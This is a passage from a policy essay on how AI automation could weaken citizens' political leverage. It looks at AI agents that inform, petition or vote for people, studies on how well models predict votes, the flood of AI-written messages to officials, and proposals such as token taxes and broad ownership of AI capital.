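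Oil seems to have become harmful once governments, instead of foreign companies, collected the profits. This suggests a problem with taxing AI companies, the obvious way to pay Ana an income when her job disappears, because the tax also makes the state depend on those companies. Leaving the profits untaxed wouldn't help her either, since a fully automated country, unlike the oil states of the 1950s, couldn't tax people's work.

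The oil evidence suggests that governments with their own money find it easier to ignore people who never had much say. It doesn't show that an established democracy would stop listening to its citizens. Nor does it show what happens when a government also stops needing soldiers, officials and workers, because no country has reached that point yet.

### An agent that informs, speaks or votes

Drago and Laine raise the hopeful possibility in a footnote that people without jobs could spend all their time on politics. That assumes they don't hand politics to their agents, and they could hand over some or all of it.

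| What the agent does | What Ana still does | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Informs her about an issue | Forms a view and votes | It can steer her view |
| Speaks for her to officials or other agents | Votes, and may approve the message | It can misstate her view, and officials may ignore it |
| Votes for her | Nothing, unless she checks | It can be wrong without anyone noticing |

An agent that informs voters can also sway them. Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that conversations with a chatbot instructed to favour one candidate moved opposing voters in Canada and Poland by around 10 points. Ana's agent wouldn't need such an instruction to influence her, since it chooses which issues she hears about. But she could also read a newspaper, and the vote would still be hers.

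In a 2024 Google DeepMind paper in *Science*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues had small groups in Britain discuss political questions. Each person wrote an opinion, and an AI drafted a statement for the whole group, using predictions of how each member would rank the drafts. The members criticised the result and the AI revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. But the participants did the thinking themselves and chose between the statements, while the AI acted as mediator, so the study provides little evidence about sending an agent to deliberate in one's place.

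Most public elections don't let AI agents vote on people's behalf. Britain, for instance, lets a voter appoint a proxy, but the proxy must be another person eligible to vote. The evidence on voting agents therefore comes from studies that ask a model to predict what somebody would choose.

### How well models predict people's votes

Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then had a language model use each transcript to answer a long social survey as that person. The model matched about 69% of people's actual answers. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated about 81% of their original answers, and the reported accuracy of 85% is the model's score relative to that.

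Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) came closer to real politics by collecting people's choices between policies from the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. They then had models predict choices the models hadn't seen. In an early version of the paper, accuracy was 69–76%, better than assuming everybody agreed with their own side's candidate on everything. The models were more accurate for liberal and college-educated people than for others.

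That last detail could matter more than the average. Suppose a million people vote on a new hospital and 52% want it. If agents misread a random fifth of the voters on each side, the hospital still wins, with 51.2%. Now suppose the agents misread 22% of supporters and 18% of opponents. They are still right about 80% of the time, but the hospital gets only 49.2% and loses. Errors that fall more heavily on one side don't cancel out, and the average accuracy doesn't show them.

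These studies also predicted views that people had formed without an agent. If Ana's agent votes for her for ten years, she may have no opinion on the hospital for it to predict. No one in the studies had a reason to corrupt the model, but a developer who wanted to build on the hospital's site would have one if a million votes depended on it. An accurate prediction of what Ana thinks on Monday also may not predict what she would think on Friday after talking to the other nurses.

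### When every agent writes to the council

Suppose a town plans to cut a bus route. Ten thousand residents would mildly prefer to keep it, and another 500 badly need it. When a letter takes an hour to write, perhaps only the 500 write, and the council learns that 500 people care a great deal. If agents write the letters, the council gets 10,500, all polite and well argued, and can't tell who needs the bus.

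Officials already have trouble telling who is behind a message. In an experiment published in 2023, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to American state legislators, some written by students and some by GPT-3. The response rate for the AI's emails was less than two percentage points lower. In 2017, the American communications regulator received about 22 million public comments on internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. The broadband industry paid for a campaign that submitted millions of them, and one college student generated over 7 million more on the other side.

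Agents that truthfully represent real people would be better than this, but officials would still have reason to discount them, just as hospitals learn less from job applications that nurses can send without effort. A council could find out how many people like the bus, to within about three percentage points, by surveying 1,000 residents. It would then probably give more weight to actions that still take effort or money, such as turning up in person or donating, and people with spare time or money would regain the advantage that agents were meant to remove.

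The council could still learn things from agents' letters that a survey would miss. Forty people might need the 6 am bus to reach their dialysis appointments, and an official's own AI could find their letters among the 10,500. The town could also ration messages. The American Economic Association lets each job-seeking economist send a special signal of interest to only two employers, which makes the signal more credible. If each resident could send five priority messages a year, Ana would have to decide what she cared about most. Her agent could choose for her, but it would be better for her to make this decision herself.

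Agents still can't supply the pressure that a government feels when it fears a revolt or a general strike, because that pressure depends on people taking to the streets. Agents could make it far easier to organise a million people, but if those people haven't attended even a council meeting in 20 years, officials may doubt that they would come.

### Decisions that only people may make

The law could reserve some decisions for people, and there are precedents. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and European data law gives people a limited right not to be subject to important decisions made purely by a machine. Governments could also let only people cast ballots, pass laws, sentence defendants and order the use of force.

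Competition is less of a problem here than in business, because a country loses little by taking a month over an election. It is more of a problem for the use of force. Human soldiers and police can refuse an order, which may be the most valuable check, but a country that kept them might lose to one with faster machines.

Such laws can also be followed in form only, as when a minister signs whatever the AI drafts. One remedy would be assemblies of randomly chosen citizens, paid to study a question for several weeks before deciding it. But if a country with 50 million adults held 20 such assemblies a year with 500 members each, a person would have about a 1% chance of serving over 50 years. Most people would take part only if towns and workplaces held assemblies too.

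### Taxing AI while people still have leverage

In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose that governments tax AI before those governments lose their reasons to help people. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models read and write, and AI companies usually charge by the token. Under a 10% token tax, a company would owe 10 cents on each $1 it bills. The country where people use the AI would collect the tax, so countries without AI companies would also benefit.

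To stop companies from under-reporting, the cloud provider that runs the model would check the number of tokens. If that failed, it would charge a standard rate for that type of model, and as a last resort it would inspect the model itself. This is less reassuring when the same firm is both the cloud provider and the AI company, since it would be checking itself. Companies that run models on their own machines also pose a problem, which Irwin and colleagues leave for future research.

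The tax would also leave out much of what it is meant to cover. It applies only to final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment, so it would exempt a chatbot that one business sells to another. If Ana's hospital replaced her with an AI, it might pay no token tax on it. Revenue could also shrink as AI gets cheaper. If the price of a token fell by 90% while use grew fivefold, the same tax rate would raise half as much.

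Irwin and colleagues base their case for acting early partly on oil states, but they overstate this evidence. They write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child deaths. Acting early still makes sense because people have the most bargaining power while their work is needed. But a later government could keep a token tax and stop sharing the revenue. Alaska's dividend survived its governor's cut partly because every resident had come to expect a cheque, so the revenue from a token tax would be harder to take away if it were paid directly to people from the first year than if it went into the general budget.

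### Giving people a stake the state can't easily take

If people broadly owned AI capital, they would receive income from it directly rather than through the government's annual budget. The government could then tax their dividends, so it would again depend on millions of taxpayers, at least formally. But shareholders who do no work couldn't put pressure on the government by withholding it, as workers can, and a government that wanted the dividends could take the shares. Votes that directors must obey, or the off switch that Trammell and Ho imagine, would give owners a power closer to a strike, but only if courts or machines honoured them.

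For this reason *The Intelligence Curse* argues that institutions alone won't be a stable solution, and favours spreading technology that keeps people economically useful. If Ana and an AI together were better at nursing than the AI alone, the state would still have a reason to train her. Keeping people useful is the most direct answer to the problem because it preserves the state's reason to listen to them instead of trying to replace it. But it works only as long as Ana adds something to what the AI can do alone, which no law can guarantee.

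### How to find out

Researchers could test how well agents would vote for people without having them cast real votes. Before a local referendum, each volunteer's agent would predict how the volunteer would vote. The volunteers would then vote in a confidential mock ballot, half of them after an evening's discussion with neighbours. If the agents' mistakes favoured one side, or the discussion changed many votes, agents shouldn't vote for people even if 90% of their predictions are right. Repeating the test with people who had used a political agent for several years would show whether they still had views of their own.

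Councils could test whether petitions still influence decisions when agents write them. The council would receive real requests, each labelled as written by a resident, written by an agent with the resident's approval, or written by an agent alone. Researchers would record what the council did about each request, since it could reply politely without acting. If approved messages from agents changed decisions as often as messages residents wrote themselves, even after the number of approved messages had grown tenfold, delegation would have given people more say.

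It will take longer to learn whether governments keep listening. As AI companies pay a growing share of taxes, political scientists could check whether policy still follows public opinion on questions where doing what people want costs the state money, such as pensions and care for the old. Countries will automate at different speeds, so researchers should be able to compare them. If democracies that got 70% of their revenue from AI were still as responsive as those that got 10%, Norway would be the right precedent. If responsiveness fell as the share rose, even in countries with strong courts and a free press, Drago and Laine would be right that good institutions aren't enough, and people in countries that were automating more slowly would have some warning.
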